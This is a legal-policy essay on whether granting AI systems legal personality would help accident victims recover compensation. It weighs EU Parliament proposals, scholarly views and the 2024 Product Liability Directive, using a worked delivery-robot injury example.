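Papakonstantinou and De Hert conceded that personality would not solve every problem. They expected a period of legal uncertainty, because legislators would be drafting the rules "within a legal vacuum", with company law as only a partial model. They also accepted that people might use a digital person to deflect or escape liability. They mentioned self-driving cars and military operations as possible examples and wrote that in such cases the option of personality "should perhaps be abolished".

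This concession is larger than it looks, because self-driving cars are among the most familiar examples of machines that could injure strangers. Excluding them would remove personality from one of the areas where people most often discuss it. On military uses, Papakonstantinou and De Hert end up close to the Parliament, whose legal affairs committee wanted human operators to bear the entire responsibility for such systems. The owner of a trading program has the same motive to hide behind a digital person as the owner of a car or weapon. Papakonstantinou and De Hert wanted to identify the dangerous cases through the risk assessments that the Parliament had also requested, but the committee's draft assigns those assessments to the national supervisory authorities, so the exceptions would depend on the institution they wanted to avoid.

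Because so much was uncertain, Papakonstantinou and De Hert proposed starting in an EU regulatory sandbox. The Parliament could hardly object in principle, since it had itself recommended experiments, pilots and sandboxes in the civil liability resolution. In a sandbox, volunteers could sign contracts with a few registered programs, and regulators could observe what happens when a program runs out of money or its owner wants to delete it. A sandbox would be much less suitable for accidents, because a cyclist hit by a delivery robot has not agreed to take part. The AI Act provides for national AI sandboxes, but participating providers remain liable under the ordinary rules for any damage their experiments cause to third parties. Regulators could therefore use such a sandbox to study how a digital person trades, but not to test whether it could replace its provider as the defendant.

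## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Papakonstantinou and De Hert claimed that legal personality for AI would increase liability. They expected AI systems to reach the public through a chain of agreements between developers, deployers and users in several countries. Someone harmed at the end of the chain would have to pay legal and technical experts to find out who was responsible. If the AI system were a legal person, the victim would face one identifiable, local defendant instead of "a string of opaque multinational organisations".

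*AI and the Law*, a 2025 discussion paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes a diagnostic system for patients. One company supplies the underlying model, a second adapts it to the medical task, a third helps to prepare the data and a fourth writes the surrounding software. If the system harms a patient, the healthcare provider probably owed her a duty of care, but it may have used the system as intended. It is less clear what the four companies owe her, and some of the evidence she needs may be a trade secret.

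### The rest of paragraph 7

To support their argument, Papakonstantinou and De Hert quoted paragraph 7 of the civil liability resolution, where the European Parliament accepted that tracing harm to a specific human input or design decision could be "very difficult or even impossible". Their quotation stops there, but Parliament went on to explain that the law can get around this obstacle by holding everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable. The victim then doesn't need to find the faulty code or the person who wrote it.

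The draft regulation annexed to the resolution applies this idea to operators. The frontend operator uses the system and benefits from it, while the backend operator continuously supplies its features, data and support. The European Parliament expected that an operator would often be the victim's first visible contact. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, even if they had taken every care or the system had acted autonomously. They would all have needed insurance, and if a system had several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault.

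Papakonstantinou and De Hert treated a search for the one responsible "someone" as the alternative to a digital person. They left out that the Parliament had already proposed letting the victim sue any operator, and this omission weakens their liability argument considerably.

The proximity argument still partly holds, because the victim has to identify an operator, who may be abroad. The European Parliament wanted producers to appoint a liability representative in the EU to handle operators' requests, not to pay victims. It did not require operators to appoint one. That hardly matters for a delivery robot, which somebody has to run in the victim's own town, but it could matter for an online service.

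But the law can provide a local contact without creating a new kind of legal person. A car is not a legal person, but a cyclist hit by one can find its insurer through the number plate, and EU law requires motor insurers to appoint a claims representative in every member state. Legislators could require the same for AI systems, and the Parliament already suggested a public register and compulsory insurance for robots in 2017.

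### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down Nadia, a pedestrian, who loses €200,000 in medical costs and earnings. A courier company runs the robot, and a navigation firm continuously updates the robot's maps and software. Suppose also that delivery robots count as high-risk, and that a court finds that the navigation firm had 70% of the control over the risk and the courier company 30%.

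| Who is liable | What Nadia receives | Who bears the loss in the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A digital person alone, with €10,000 and no insurance | €10,000, or 5% | Nadia bears €190,000 |
| A digital person alone, fully insured | €200,000 | The insurer, and indirectly whoever pays the premiums |
| Both operators, jointly and severally | €200,000 if either can pay | Navigation firm €140,000, courier €60,000, if both can pay |
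| Both operators and the digital person, jointly and severally | €200,000 if either operator can pay, €10,000 if neither can | Depends on the share assigned to the digital person |

In the third case, Nadia can sue the courier company, whose name is on the robot. The company pays her the full €200,000 and then recovers €140,000 from the navigation firm. If the navigation firm is bankrupt, the courier company bears that share too. Experts can argue for years over the 70/30 split, but under the European Parliament's draft Nadia would have been paid before it was settled, because an operator could claim from the others only after paying the victim in full.

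Adding the digital person as an extra defendant gives Nadia at most another €10,000, and only when the operators can't pay. It could make her worse off if each defendant owed only its own share. Suppose the court assigned half the responsibility to the digital person. The two operators would then owe €100,000 between them, the digital person would pay €10,000 of its own €100,000, and Nadia would not recover the remaining €90,000.

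Who pays depends on the digital person's assets, its insurance and the liability of the people behind it. Papakonstantinou and De Hert don't specify any of these in their 2020 post, and Papakonstantinou doesn't in his lecture or his interview with Boye. His comparison with the people behind a company doesn't establish whether the people behind a digital person would be liable, since shareholders normally don't pay a company's debts. The claim that personality increases liability is true if the digital person is fully insured or is added to the existing defendants, but false if a poorly funded digital person replaces them.

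The Parliament's scheme also capped an operator's compensation, at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. People harmed in the same accident would have had to share the capped amount. If ten passengers each lost €400,000 through injury, they would have received half of their losses under the draft, although they could have pursued other claims, for example against the manufacturer.

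### Assets and liability shields

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies observed that a legal person could in theory have duties and no rights, but would be useless as a defendant because it could not own anything to pay with. The group gave the example of a fully autonomous car that is liable instead of its operator. Someone has to give the car money or pay for its insurance. If the funds match what victims receive today, personality is "a mere formality". If the funds are too small, victims will try to sue whoever benefits from the car, as creditors sometimes do when a company can't pay.

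This is a good argument about how much victims receive, but it doesn't fully answer the proximity argument, since a formality can still help a victim find the right defendant. The group's rule for two operators was worse for Nadia than the Parliament's. It placed strict liability on the operator with more control, so she would first have to find out whether that was the courier company or the navigation firm. The experts saw this uncertainty and wanted legislators to name the liable operator in advance, which for autonomous cars could be the provider that enters the car in the national register.

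A year earlier, in March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, had written an open letter to the Commission opposing the status of electronic person (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed the letter, which called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". UP' Magazine counted 220 signatories and quoted one of their legal arguments, that a robot's status can't follow the model of the legal person because a legal person has human beings behind it to represent and direct it. This objection is stronger against a robot acting alone than against the digital person, which Papakonstantinou and De Hert expected humans to run.

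Some opponents also feared that electronic personality would shield manufacturers from liability. Konstantinos Amoiridis reports this worry in Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* and suggests a register of the users, producers and other parties behind each AI agent, which would help victims find them. The agent's legal status would bundle these parties' responsibilities. However, he also suggests that the money robots earn could be the sole source of compensation, and a robot that injures someone on its first day at work would have earned almost nothing.

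Joanna Bryson and two co-authors made the liability shield their main objection in 2017. Chesterman treats the same concern as a problem of incentives in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), arguing that if electronic persons could be liable, existing persons would have a reason to transfer risks to them. Companies also let investors transfer risks, but Chesterman notes that the law allows this to encourage investment. The law also has safeguards, since a company must usually show its limited liability in its name, and courts can sometimes look behind the company to the people who abused it.

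Those safeguards don't always work for a new kind of legal person. In the 1980s the International Tin Council, an organisation of states with its own legal personality, ran up large debts while supporting the price of tin. The price collapsed, the Council could not pay, and the English courts refused to make the member states pay. Creditors of digital persons could face the same problem unless the law specifies from the start when an owner has to pay.

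Legislators could remove the shield by keeping operators and owners fully liable. But then the digital person would add little for Nadia beyond a name in a register, as the last row of the table suggests. Compulsory insurance would make it more useful, although the insurance could cover the robot or its operator directly, without a digital person.

### "Could" and "should"

Chesterman argues that lawmakers could create legal persons for AI, but that this doesn't show they should. He thinks people often overstate the gaps in liability. In his 2026 chapter, he recommends traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harm, all of which existing legal persons can provide. This rightly puts the burden of proof on advocates of a new kind of legal person, who have to identify a benefit that insurance or a change in liability rules can't provide.

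Bryson goes further and argues that personhood for any artefact would break justice and democracy, because no artefact can be the peer of a human. That reason is too broad, since companies aren't the peers of humans either, and it is still useful for the law to let them own property and be liable for debts. Her warning about how easily people can copy software is more relevant to compensation. If an owner can register a new digital person for every delivery robot, each with €10,000, a fleet of a thousand robots has €10 million, but Nadia can still recover at most €10,000.

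Schollaert defends legal personality for AI in *AI and Legal Personality in Private Law* (2023). She argues that legislators can give personality to any entity and choose its rights and duties, so differences between AI systems and humans don't rule it out. In her view, many objections to AI personality in liability law are less convincing than they seem. Personality could close the accountability gap and ease the victim's burden of proof. She thinks it is worth considering, though not a complete solution.

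Schollaert is right that personality is flexible, but personality eases the burden of proof only when combined with a suitable liability rule. Nadia doesn't have to prove fault if either the robot or the courier company is strictly liable. If the robot is liable only for carelessness, she has to prove that it was careless, and the law first needs a standard for a careful robot. The Law Commission raises this problem for professional work, where an AI system may be better than a human expert at some tasks and worse at others.

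The Law Commission is more sympathetic to personality than the Parliament was in 2020. It says personality could close liability gaps, and that separate liability could encourage developers to innovate and might give AI systems themselves an incentive to avoid causing harm. Chesterman had doubted the last point because a fine would change a system's behaviour only if the system was programmed to seek economic gain. The Law Commission's arguments against personality are that it could shield people from liability and that letting AI systems hold assets would be complex. It calls personality a potentially "streamlined solution" but finds it unclear whether any current system is advanced enough.

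The paper does not recommend this and contains no proposals for reform, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the Law Commission's web page announcing it. English law has not changed in the meantime. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, and that people and businesses can still be liable for harm linked to its use.

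### EU product liability law from December 2026

The Parliament's regulation on operators never became law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the system did. The directive would not have made operators strictly liable or required insurance. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

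The other proposal became the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive on defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

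The new directive expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable without fault, but only if the product is defective, meaning it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by software updates under its control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

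Suppose a Korean company made the robot that hit Nadia. If the robot is defective, she can sue the manufacturer, the company that imported the robot into the EU and any authorised representative the manufacturer has there. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, the company that stored and shipped the robot can be liable. If Nadia can't identify any of these in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one of them or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. If several companies are liable, they can be jointly and severally liable. No liable company can exclude its liability to her by contract.

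Nadia still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union has made this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and Nadia shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

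For physical injuries, this provides much of what Papakonstantinou and De Hert wanted from proximity. Nadia can sue a defendant in the EU without reconstructing the whole supply chain, and that defendant is an ordinary company that may well have more than €10,000.

### The remaining gaps

Some victims will still go without compensation. The Law Commission imagines a thoroughly tested cleaning robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Even unlikely harm counts as foreseeable in negligence law, but nobody has breached a duty if everyone took reasonable precautions. The EU directive would help if a court regarded the accident as evidence of a defect. However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. Strict liability backed by insurance would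 cover such victims, whether the liable party was a digital person or the operator.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert's proposal has a stronger case when the software is foreign. If a consumer buys a program directly from a website outside the EU, there may be no importer or distributor to sue, and no company stores or ships the product. The AI Act requires some foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, who might also count as an authorised representative under the Product Liability Directive, but many ordinary programs have none. Registering the program as a digital person could give the victim a defendant in the EU. But if the EU can make a foreign company register and fund a digital person, it can also make the company appoint and fund a liable representative.

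The directive also excludes most financial losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for losses that result from death or injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, or the destruction of private data. If Eleni's translation program gets a price wrong and a business customer loses €200,000, the customer has to rely on its contract, under which it can currently sue Eleni. If a digital person with €10,000 had signed the contract instead and Eleni's own liability were limited, the customer would recover 5% of its loss.

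Legal personality alone is least able to help victims when the defendant is insolvent. The EU's product liability directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims whose defendants are insolvent or no longer exist, and it does not require anyone to carry insurance. The Parliament's 2020 draft would have protected Nadia better against insolvency than current product liability law does, because it would have required both of the robot's operators to have insurance before its first delivery.
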